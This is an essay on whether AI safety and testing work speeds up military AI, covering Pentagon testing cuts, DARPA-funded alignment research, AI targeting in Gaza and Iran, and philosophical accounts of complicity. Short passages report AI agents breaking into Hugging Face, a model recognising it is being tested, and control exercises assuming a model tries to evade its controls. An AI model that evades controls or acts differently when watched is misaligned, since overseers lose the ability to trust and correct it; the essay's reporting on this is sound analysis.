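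The objection that safety and security work speeds up military AI combines several effects. A safer system is less likely to fail each time someone uses it, so people use it more or for riskier tasks. The methods that made it reliable may also make it more capable, and other companies and countries may copy them. Respected safety researchers also lend a program legitimacy by joining it, even if they don't change the software.

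### When fewer failures per use means more failures

Suppose an army uses an AI system to identify targets 1,000 times a year, and the system makes a serious mistake 2 percent of the time, for a total of 20 mistakes. Safety engineers cut the rate to 1 percent, and the improvement leads commanders to use the system 3,000 times the next year. It then makes 30 serious mistakes, 50 percent more than before, even though each use is half as likely to go wrong.

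Total failures equal the number of uses times the failure rate. If engineers halve the rate, total failures fall only if usage less than doubles. If they cut the rate by 90%, usage would have to grow tenfold to cancel the gain.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024. That growth probably had little to do with safety work, and the objection that safety work speeds up military AI should count only the uses it causes. Suppose the army's leaders would have used a system 2,000 times whatever its faults, and engineers cut its mistakes from 40 to 30. The case for safety work is therefore stronger when leaders are in a hurry to use AI, as Hegseth is.

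The total also depends on what the system replaces. If people would otherwise have done the extra 2,000 tasks in the first example, switching to AI reduces total mistakes if they would have gotten more than 0.5 percent of those tasks wrong. But if the extra tasks are strikes that nobody would have had time to plan, the AI's mistakes on them are all additional. Those mistakes may also be worse if commanders who used to have the system sort photographs now let it recommend targets.

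Outsiders can't supply these numbers, and insiders may not be able to either, since some project officials in the survey NPR reported did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems.

### Old advice and a new limit

People worried about AI debated this question before the Pentagon signed its large contracts with AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, probably from about 2023, collects eleven experts' views on whether someone who fears AI should take a job that makes it more capable. One thought the harm of hastening AGI before anyone could control it far outweighed any influence gained from inside. Another pointed out that about 6,000 authors had attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher would barely change the pace. The same expert warned that "even a pure gain in safety" could be dangerous if it hid evidence of later problems, or led people to deploy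 models they would otherwise have thought too risky.

These experts were mostly thinking about AI companies and how soon AGI would arrive. AI systems now do much of the leading companies' research, so the pace depends less on the number of human researchers than it did. But the warning about deployment has become more relevant. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, argues that the main limit on military AI used to be capability and is becoming trust. Agencies restrict what a system can read and do. If they were confident in its alignment, they could give it more data, connect it to command systems or let it run cyber operations on the open internet.

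In its paper, CNAS argues that better alignment would let the military use AI more widely. It wants this to happen and recommends that the government pay for alignment research. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation worried about AI catastrophes, helped fund the paper.

The paper also gives a good reason to do the work anyway. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent on a game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right. A targeting system that had similarly learned the wrong goal would get better at finding the wrong targets as it became more capable, so the failure rate would not stay at 2 percent while safety researchers kept away.

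### Which work can stop a deployment

The objection applies much more to some jobs than to others.

| Work | What improves | Likely effect on military use | Power to stop a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Thieves find the model harder to copy | Small, unless poor security was the obstacle | Only for officials who approve systems for a network |
| Independent testing | Decision-makers learn how the system fails | Less use after bad results, more after good ones | Some, if a rule requires the test |
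| Robustness research | The system copes better with unfamiliar conditions | More use | None |
| Improving targeting models | The system finds targets faster or more accurately | More use | None |

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, has the model. Protecting the weights does little to make a weapon more reliable, and it slows the spread of dangerous capabilities, so the objection is weakest here. An engineer who secures the servers has no veto over what runs on them. The officials who grant an "authorization to operate" on a Pentagon network do have one, but Hegseth's strategy lists such authorizations among the "blockers" that his board can clear away, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The summary also describes monthly reports on how fast the main AI projects deploy, which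 give project managers an incentive to treat a security review as a delay.

Robustness research helps a system work in smoke, under jamming or against an enemy who is trying to fool it. A researcher may do this work to keep the system from misidentifying civilians, but it also lets commanders use the system in conditions where they would otherwise have kept it off. Improving targeting models can likewise lead to more strikes as well as more accurate ones, and the people who do it can only hope that the benefit of accuracy outweighs the harm from the additional strikes.

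Testers can report that a system isn't ready. Whether that stops anything depends on who has to listen.

### The cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. The armed services run most tests themselves. The office oversees the tests and tells Congress whether a weapon would work in combat. By law, a major weapon normally cannot go into full production until its operational tests are complete and the director has reported on them. Production can go ahead even if the report is unfavorable, so the director can delay a weapon and embarrass its sponsors but cannot veto it.

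In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He wrote that it performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office went from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30. The posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 by January 2026.

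The office oversaw 265 weapons programs in 2024 and 173 in 2025, partly because the Pentagon canceled or merged some. Remaining staff told GAO auditors that they each had to cover more programs, including some in fields they did not know. They lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. They thought troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. GAO also found that the changes streamlined some processes.

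AI projects may avoid the office's oversight entirely if the services develop them through the Pentagon's fast track for new weapons. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-track efforts, according to a letter from members of Congress that Senator Warren's office (2026) published. Staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. The members also complained that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. By then, Congress had passed a law directing the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job.

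Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports that former officials were less alarmed. They thought the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, since the military services would still do their own testing. The evidence of harm so far is mostly what staff told auditors, and a missed fault may take years to show up in combat.

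The cuts are also evidence against the claim that all safety work speeds up military AI. Hegseth removed testers to get weapons sooner, but he would have had a reason to hire more if independent testing mainly sped up fielding. He may have misjudged this, because the GAO thinks programs deliver on time more easily when they involve testers early. But a tester who works with the developers from the start is partly helping them finish, while an independent tester who arrives near the end can more easily report that the weapon does not work. Someone who wants to avoid accelerating military AI should probably prefer independent testing posts, though Hegseth has left fewer of them.

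### Whether AI safety language weakens military standards

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue that AI safety researchers can weaken military safety without making any system work better. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they accuse AI companies and safety organizations of replacing strict engineering terms with vague ones, which they call "safety revisionism".

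They follow the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of risk. He held that in a democracy, engineers measure a risk and society decides how much of it to accept. Engineers can then express that limit as a number. On one common scale, the strictest grade of safety system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the loosest at most once in ten.

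A traditional safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets its safety limit for a specific use in a defined environment. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies use the term for general claims about a model, such as that it will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining such a catastrophe or stating how unlikely it must be. "Red-teaming" has also changed meaning. In computer security, it means staging an attack to see whether an organization notices and responds, but in AI it usually means coaxing a model into harmful answers and then training it not to give them. A commander would learn little from this about whether the model can distinguish an ambulance from a troop carrier.

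Khlaaf and Myers West think these habits have already reached the Pentagon. Its Task Force Lima was supposed to work out how to evaluate general-purpose AI models for defense. They say it measured broad capabilities instead of applying established safety methods, and that it ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

A general test cannot show that a model is safe for a particular military use. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, in conditions like those of real use. After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can be equally confident only that the system fails less than about once in 100 uses. General tests can still rule a model out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues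 that standard sets of test problems can screen out weak systems and reveal risky behavior before deployment.

Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing about who is to blame for weakened testing. They quote Vice President Vance dismissing "hand-wringing about safety" and argue that loose talk about alignment had made safety easy to dismiss. That may be partly true, but Hegseth has weakened testing without borrowing the language of AI safety. He also cut the operational testing office, which had used traditional methods for four decades.

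They also treat the idea that AI might work against its operators as speculation. That was easier to defend when they published in April 2025 than after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Traditional tests assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. CNAS reports that in some evaluations Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. CNAS recommends exercises in which testers assume the model is trying to get around its controls, which a tester who knew only Starr's methods might not think to run.

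### The dispute over DARPA's alignment research

In early 2026 the software company AE Studio invited alignment researchers to join a program paid for by DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research. The company planned to choose six people with untested ideas for understanding or controlling AI. Its engineers would work on each idea for two weeks, and the researcher would receive $1,000 for about four hours of work. The best project might continue for three months.

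One opponent of war responded to the announcement by arguing that armed forces are the worst possible customers because they want AI that is dangerous by design. The critic compared the announcement to an oil company recruiting people for cleaner drilling at an environmental conference, and thought that AI needed firm moral principles as well as alignment with a military. The point has some force, because a customer who wanted a model that rarely declines requests could use alignment methods to get one.

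Supporters answered that DARPA was paying for basic research, in the same category as ordinary government science grants. They also said that the Department of War would build AI with or without alignment researchers, and that its systems would be worse without them. They added that the department had good reason to pay for alignment because it could not deploy AI that hid its aims or behaved unpredictably.

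The last two claims are hard to combine. If the Pentagon will not deploy AI it cannot trust, refusing to help may delay deployment. If it will deploy the AI anyway, refusing makes the AI worse, but the Pentagon also has less reason to pay for alignment. The Department of War strategy accepts "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed, which suggests that refusing would mostly leave worse systems in use. The critic has a stronger case with systems that would act unsupervised for long periods, since officials may wait until they trust those.

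In *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, Rosenblatt (2025), the chief executive of AE Studio, argues that alignment can carry a "negative tax", meaning that it makes AI more capable. His best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers people rate highly. Researchers developed it partly to make models less harmful, and companies adopted it because it made models much more useful. AE Studio's *Media & writing* page sums up the firm's July 2026 Wall Street Journal article by saying that winning the AI race and making AI safe "are the same problem". Rosenblatt sells this kind of research, so he has a reason to present it that way. Anyone worried about acceleration would see the added capability as a drawback.

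Such methods can also spread. DARPA's CLARA program, which funds AI that people can check mathematically, requires researchers to release their software for anyone to use, according to the grants website Granted AI. The same software could help a hospital prevent mistakes or a foreign drone maker build a better drone.

Six two-week projects are too small to speed up military AI noticeably. The program would probably affect legitimacy more, because the organizers hoped that a success would persuade the government to spend much more on alignment. That could be its greatest benefit, if the research is open. One prospective applicant asked who would own the results and what approval researchers would need to publish them. Researchers should get the answers in writing before they join, because a method that only the Pentagon may use would make its AI more reliable but wouldn't make other organizations'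 AI safer.

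## Whether military and surveillance uses of AI are wrong

A researcher who makes military AI more reliable has little to regret if the military uses it well. People can only be complicit in someone else's wrongdoing, so an applicant first has to decide whether armed forces and intelligence agencies are using AI unethically.

Critics make three claims, often together. Some think all military work is wrong. Others object only to certain uses, such as autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, whichever country is responsible. Others think a particular government behaves so badly that nobody should help its forces. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Sofia Liguori left over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, and because she could not stand working for a company that would help kill people. If she objected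 only to those two governments, she could still work for the Finnish army, but her objection to helping kill people would rule that out too.

### The case for defense work

The case for allowing some military uses of AI starts from self-defense. If people may use force to protect themselves and others from an attacker, they may organize a state to do it for them, and the state needs weapons before the attack comes. Since Russia invaded in 2022, Ukrainian engineers have used AI to keep drones on target when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. If all military AI is wrong, these engineers are doing wrong, and few people believe that.

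Supporters add that effective weapons can prevent a war, because a government that expects to lose is less likely to attack. This is plausible but hard to prove, since there may be several reasons why a war didn't happen. A rival may also see the weapons as preparation for an attack and build more of its own.

Another argument is that better information spares civilians, for instance by helping a commander tell a bakery from an arms depot. The evidence for this is thin. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined strikes in Somalia, where American forces received Project Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Harm increased, but Trump had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier that year, so AI may have had little to do with it. Shabibi also describes the 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of the Islamic State, during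 which Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed but could not identify who was inside. American helicopters attacked it, killing two men and maiming a third. The survivor said they were farm laborers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

Supporters also argue that elected governments, not engineers, should decide when to use force. That is a good argument against sabotaging a weapon from inside, but a much weaker one against turning down a job, since voters choose who commands the army, not who has to build its software. Voters also can't judge programs they don't know about, and foreigners whom the weapons may kill have no vote.

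### Pacifists and just war theorists

Some pacifists think killing is wrong even to stop a killer. Others accept that a just war is possible in theory, but think modern wars kill so many innocent people, and leaders misjudge them so often, that nobody should support one. They can point to *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared campaigns against governments and occupiers from 1900 to 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. But many of these campaigns were against the campaigners' own rulers, so the results are weaker evidence about how to stop an invading army.

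Just war theorists accept that some wars are right but deny that a just cause justifies every means. Ukraine may have every right to fight and still commit a crime if it bombs a Russian school. They disagree about soldiers who follow all the rules but fight for an unjust cause. Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to fight. Jeff McMahan replied in *Killing in War* (2009) that soldiers with an unjust cause have no right to kill people who are only defending themselves, even if they follow the rules.

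If McMahan is right, an engineer cannot justify targeting software by showing that it hits only soldiers, because the war itself may be unjust. The engineer usually can't check in advance whether the software will be used in an unjust war. Someone who joined the Pentagon in 2024 could not have known that the United States would attack Iran in February 2026.

Walzer and McMahan both accept limits on how anyone may fight, and two of these limits are also law. Distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. They must do everything feasible to verify a target, and they must treat a person as a civilian if doubt remains. Proportionality allows an attack that will also kill civilians unless the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the military advantage. Destroying a missile battery that is about to fire on a city might justify putting a few people nearby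 at risk, but killing one junior fighter at home would hardly justify killing fifteen of his relatives.

AI is better suited to distinction than to proportionality, because testers can measure how often a system misidentifies a target. They have no agreed answers for checking its judgments of proportionality, since reasonable commanders disagree about what counts as excessive harm to civilians.

### Sparrow and Arkin on autonomous weapons

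In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not foresee everything a learning system would do, and they may have warned that it could go wrong. The commander sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody would be responsible, so using such weapons would be unethical. He compared them to child soldiers, who are neither fully under their commanders' control nor fully responsible for what they do.

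The natural reply is that a commander who knowingly takes a risk is responsible for the result, just as an officer who fires inaccurate artillery into a town is. This is convincing when the commander knows how often the weapon fails. It is less convincing when nobody has tested the weapon properly, although the commander might then be to blame for using it at all. If this reply is right, testers help establish responsibility as well as reduce mistakes, because a commander who has read an honest test report cannot later plead ignorance.

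Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots could behave better in war than people do. He cited a 2006 Army survey of American troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians. He argued that a robot would not shoot out of fear or revenge, and that it could hold fire until it had confirmed its target because it would not have to protect itself. He proposed an "ethical governor", a separate program that would allow a planned attack only if the mission required it and no rule forbade it.

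Arkin was describing what machines might one day do, and he has supported a moratorium until they can do it. His governor would also depend on accurate data, since a rule against attacking schools would not protect a school that its database lists as a naval base.

Sparrow and Arkin could both be right, because a weapon might kill fewer civilians and still leave nobody to blame for the ones it killed. Suppose soldiers would kill ten civilians in a battle and an autonomous weapon would kill five. Sparrow's argument would still rule out the weapon, so five more civilians would die. Having someone to blame doesn't seem worth those five lives, unless blame also saves lives later by making officers more careful. It probably does, but nobody knows how many. Human Rights Watch (2026) emphasizes keeping meaningful human control over decisions to use force.

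### Profiles from bought data

Many phone apps collect users' locations, and data brokers sell them. The records often carry a device number in place of a name, but the place where a phone is kept overnight is usually its owner's home, and property records can supply the name. Daytime stops show where the owner works, and other stops may show visits to a clinic, a mosque or a protest. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of 1.5 million phone users.

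AI can match records from different data brokers despite misspelled names, add what people have posted online, guess at their politics or health, and write a summary that an official can search by typing a question. An analyst could do all this by hand for one suspect, but AI makes it possible to profile everyone. If an analyst needed eight hours per person, profiling 260 million American adults would keep about a million analysts busy for a year. If a model could do it for ten cents a person, it would cost $26 million.

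American law still allows agencies to buy information that they might need a judge's permission to demand. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think this ruling applied to data it bought. The NSA has acknowledged buying some Americans' internet records without a warrant. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

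Defenders of government data purchases can fairly ask why the government alone should be barred from buying data that advertisers and foreign spies can buy. One answer is that the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people. The purchases can also do harm without an arrest, because people may stay home from a protest if they know officials can list everyone there. Buying the data is lawful mainly because legislators have not banned it. For most of American history they had little need to, because watching everyone cost too much.

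Buying data to trace a phone that visited a foreign weapons laboratory is much easier to defend than profiling a whole population. A contract that permits "any lawful use" could allow both, which helps explain why domestic mass surveillance was one of the two uses Anthropic refused.

### Targeting in Gaza

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza. One tracked mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of the north. "The Gospel" generated lists of buildings to attack. "Lavender" rated residents by their suspected links to armed groups so that the military could label them as targets. "Where's Daddy?" was supposed to report when a target was at a particular place, such as the family home.

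*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), the best-known account of how officers used these tools, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said that early in the war, the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter.

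The system was reportedly wrong about 10 percent of the time, which could mean that it misidentified thousands of civilians, according to West Point's Lieber Institute. Ten percent of the 37,000 people on the list is 3,700, but that isn't a count of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it described a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say such tools are only a very preliminary part of choosing targets. The military also denies deliberately targeting civilians, according to The American Israelite's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*.

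Israel used AI to produce targets in large numbers, but how carefully people reviewed them is disputed, and the records that could settle the dispute are secret. Human Rights Watch called for impartial investigations into whether the tools had unlawfully contributed to civilian deaths. It sent the Israeli military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer four months later. By then the Gaza Health Ministry had counted more than 40,000 dead, and nobody has shown how many of them would have lived if the military had chosen its targets without AI.

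In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violated the laws of war. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI supplied targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

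If the officers told Abraham the truth, the worst decisions were human ones. Twenty seconds is too short to seriously verify a target, and accepting 15 civilian deaths for any junior fighter is very hard to reconcile with proportionality. AI mattered because it let the army apply that policy to tens of thousands of people. Better engineering would not have fixed the policy, because the army would still have bombed family homes even if Lavender had never misidentified anyone.

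### The 2026 strikes on Iran

The United States also used AI on a large scale when it and Israel attacked Iran. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, powered partly by Anthropic's Claude, suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The operation's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the system could also read damage reports after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes. By the White House's count, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

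The mistaken strike on a school took place in the city of Minab on the first day. The research group Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Trump has said he doesn't think the United States did it, but the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry found that it did. The building had once been part of the neighboring Revolutionary Guard base. An American analyst had identified it as a school up to seven years earlier, but the people who prepared the targets did not know.

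Accounts differ on whether AI had any part in this. Klare writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who think the school was on a list that people had compiled over decades. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the mistake, since an internet search would have turned up the school. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. The human explanation has more support so far, but much of it comes from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by July.

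AI may have contributed indirectly by setting a pace that people could not match. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that information on targets was badly out of date, because they were rushing to supply targets at the start of the war. They could have gone slower, and if checking a target took two hours, about 86 analysts working eight-hour days could have checked all 13,000 in those 38 days.

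If the report is accurate, Sparrow's worry about a gap in responsibility does not apply to this strike, because identifiable commanders ignored a warning and approved it. So far, though, no one has been held to account in public.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime through indiscriminate attacks, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission cited the strike on the school and another that killed 22 civilians in and around a sports complex. It also found that Iran's government had committed crimes against humanity while crushing protests. Those crimes might bear on whether the war had a just cause, but they don't excuse bombing a school.

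The strike is weak evidence that military AI is wrong in itself, but much stronger evidence about how this government fights. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the civilian protection center, told the Associated Press that Hegseth's cuts there stopped its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not attack. Someone who accepts defense work in principle could reasonably refuse to work for Hegseth for this reason, and might reconsider under a different secretary. The same facts could also make someone want to do the civilian protection work that Bryant did.

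## The complicity of engineers who build components

Suppose a targeting model mistakes a family's van for a rocket launcher. An officer with 20 seconds to check each target approves the strike, and a missile kills everyone in the van. The officer's commanders did something seriously wrong by setting that pace when they knew the model often misidentified vehicles. But four other people also contributed to the strike. An engineer trained the model using a free image library that a stranger had written. An analyst designed the data collection that determined where the model searched. A tester who could have blocked the model's release approved it. None of the four chose the van, and each can point to someone who had more to do with the deaths.

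### Causing, contributing and condoning

The commanders and the officer caused the deaths in the plainest sense, since they decided to fire. The engineer contributed by helping them. Some legal theorists think this difference is fundamental, because nobody can cause another person's free choice, only influence it. Bazargan-Forward (2017) disagrees in *Complicity*. Suppose someone who wants an enemy dead either asks a friend who is 60 percent likely to kill him or builds a machine that works 60 percent of the time. If the enemy dies, the person seems equally to blame either way. So the engineer can't escape blame just because an officer made the final decision.

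The engineer would intend the deaths if he or she wanted them, either as an end or as a means. More likely, the engineer only foresaw that a model with a known error rate would eventually kill the wrong people. Lawyers disagree about whether foresight is enough to make someone an accomplice. The American judge Learned Hand held in 1938 that accomplices must want the crime to succeed, while others argue that knowingly helping is enough.

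Condoning means excusing or forgiving someone else's wrong. A colleague who excuses the strike on the van did not contribute to it, but may contribute to the next one if commanders learn that nobody minds. In *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, Mellema (2016) likewise separates condoning harm from enabling or facilitating it, and holds that only someone who contributes to the harm is an accomplice.

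### Kutz on joining a shared project

When thousands of people take part in a wrong, one person's contribution may make no difference. The philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the example of the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, 8,000 airmen flew in 1,000 planes, and the firestorm killed about 35,000 civilians, though a commission of historians later put the toll at no more than 25,000. If one plane had stayed at its base, just as many people would have died. People commonly assume that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled it. On that assumption, none of the airmen is accountable for the deaths.

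Kutz rejects the assumption. His "Complicity Principle" holds people accountable for the wrongs they intentionally take part in, "independently of the actual difference I make". They need only a "participatory intention", which means intending to do their part in something a group does together. When one friend brings wine and another brings cheese, both can say "we had a picnic". In the same way, each airman can say "we bombed Dresden". Bazargan-Forward thinks this is on the right track, and gives the example of a villain who collects hundreds of small donations to hire a hitman. The villain raises far more than the hitman costs, so no single donation is necessary, but the donors are hardly innocent.

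The engineer who trained the targeting model easily meets Kutz's condition, because the job was to help the military find and strike targets. On this view, the engineer is no less accountable if someone else would have done the job, though that matters a great deal when people calculate their impact.

A person can be accountable without being a murderer, however. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* suggests that the airmen owed regret, remembrance, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2000) argues that the right response also depends on a person's relationship to the victims. The engineer might owe the family's relatives an honest account of why the model failed, while the commanders might owe them a trial.

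Kutz also considers people who say they never joined anything. One is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe the company puts some of them in land mines. Another is Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university laboratory takes Defense Department money for technology that will probably end up in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she can't plausibly describe it without mentioning that project.

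Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, thinks this reply relies too much on psychology, since some people deceive themselves well enough to believe such a story comfortably. She would ask whether a person's description of their job fits the rules and aims of the organization. Her example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the Nazi SS who prosecuted camp officers for corruption and unauthorized killings. He could see himself as an upright judge only by ignoring what the SS was for. The same question applies to the Pentagon, though the comparison is extreme. A tester who says "I only measure" describes the job accurately if leaders act on the measurements, but is mainly supplying paperwork if they waive every failed test.

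### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked in war zones, and the philosopher Robert Goodin think Kutz confuses joining a project with contributing to it. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they argue that a person is complicit if they voluntarily contribute to a wrong and know, or should have known, both that they are contributing and that it is wrong. Lawson (2013) reaches a similar position by widening Kutz's principle from intentional to knowing participation. This matters most for the author of the image library, who never joined the army's project but might know that the army uses the library.

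How much blame a complicit person deserves, before anyone counts the good they did, depends on four factors. Lepora and Goodin state this in words in their book. The summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes it as

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*).

*B* is the badness of the wrong itself, which can differ from the blame its main perpetrator deserves. Suppose Sam forces Jim to shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame, because Jim acted under duress. Similarly, a developer who fakes test results may deserve more blame than a commander who trusted them.

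*R* is responsibility for the contribution. It depends on how freely the person acted and on what they knew, or should have found out, about the contribution and the wrong. If they had no choice or could not have known, *R* is zero and so is the blame. An engineer who would lose a job by refusing has less freedom than one with three other offers, but still has a choice.

*C* is the size of the contribution, and much of it depends on "centrality". To measure this, Lepora and Goodin weight each way the wrong might come about by its probability, then add up the weights of those in which the person's act is necessary. Suppose that if the army carries out reckless strikes, there is a 50 percent chance it will use this engineer's model, a 30 percent chance it will use a rival's and a 20 percent chance it will use none. The engineer's work is necessary only in the first case, so its centrality is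 0.5. A contribution also counts for more if it comes late in the chain of events, if nobody can reverse it, or if the person helped to plan the wrong.

Lepora and Goodin hold that being replaceable reduces a person's blame, though rarely to nothing. They judge acts by what people could expect beforehand. A back-up assassin who never has to fire is still complicit, because the first assassin's gun might have jammed.

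*S* is how far the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A person can bear a lot of blame even when *S* is zero, so an engineer who hates how the army uses the model may still be complicit.

### Scoring the four people

Lepora and Goodin do not fix a scale for every factor, so the numbers here are invented. The reckless strikes have a badness of 10. Responsibility and contribution run from 0 to 1, and shared purpose from 0 to 10.

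| Person | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester who approved the release | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Engineer who trained the targeting model | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Analyst who designed the data collection | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Author of the image library | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The engineer's score is (0.8 × 10 × 0.3) + (0.8 × 1) = 3.2. The tester ranks first in this version because they had seen the model fail and the army would often have had to wait if they had said no. The engineer and the analyst both wanted the army to strike faster, which was part of the commanders' aim, but neither wanted officers to skip the checks. The analyst knew less about how officers would use the data.

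Modest changes to the story reorder the list.

| What changes | New responsibility | New contribution | New blame | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer faked the results, and the tester could not have found out | 0 | 0.4 | Tester: 0 | Last |
| A superior would have overruled the tester three times out of four | 0.9 | 0.1 | Tester: 0.9 | Third |
| The analyst also wrote the rule for whom to treat as a suspect | 0.8 | 0.5 | Analyst: 4.8 | First |
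| The library's author adapted it to drone footage at the army's request | 0.9 | 0.3 | Author: 2.7 | Third |

The gap between 3.6 and 3.2 is meaningless because the numbers are made up. But the changes show that an applicant should find out how much they would know in a job and how often the decision would really depend on them. The power to block a release, which makes a testing job attractive, also makes the tester more blameworthy for approving a bad system. Lepora and Goodin add that a special duty increases blame, as when a lifeguard ignores a drowning swimmer whom other people on the beach could also have saved. Testers have such a duty because others rely on them to check the system.

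Oddly, badness affects only the first part of the formula, so someone who shares the purpose of a petty theft gets as much extra blame as someone who shares the purpose of a massacre. If the strikes had a badness of 5, the engineer would score 2.0 and the tester 1.8, and the engineer would rank higher only because the wrong was less serious. Multiplying both parts by badness, and rescaling shared purpose to match, would fix this.

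### General tools, secret uses and updates

The library's author scores low because thousands of people use the library for other things and the author can't keep track of them all. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* holds that a researcher who improves facial recognition in general contributes to later abuses but may deserve no blame. By contrast, consultants who customize and install a biometric database so that an oppressive government can track innocent people take part in the wrong themselves. Most engineers who train general models at AI companies fall in between. They build for everyone, but once their company signs a military contract, they know the military is a customer.

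A supplier's blame also depends on what the customer does. Lepora and Goodin imagine a scientist who sells the same bomb component to two governments. One tests its bomb in the middle of the ocean, and the other drops its bomb on thousands of civilians. The sale to the second government is worse, other things being equal. A company can't know for certain what a customer will do, but it can look at what the customer has done before.

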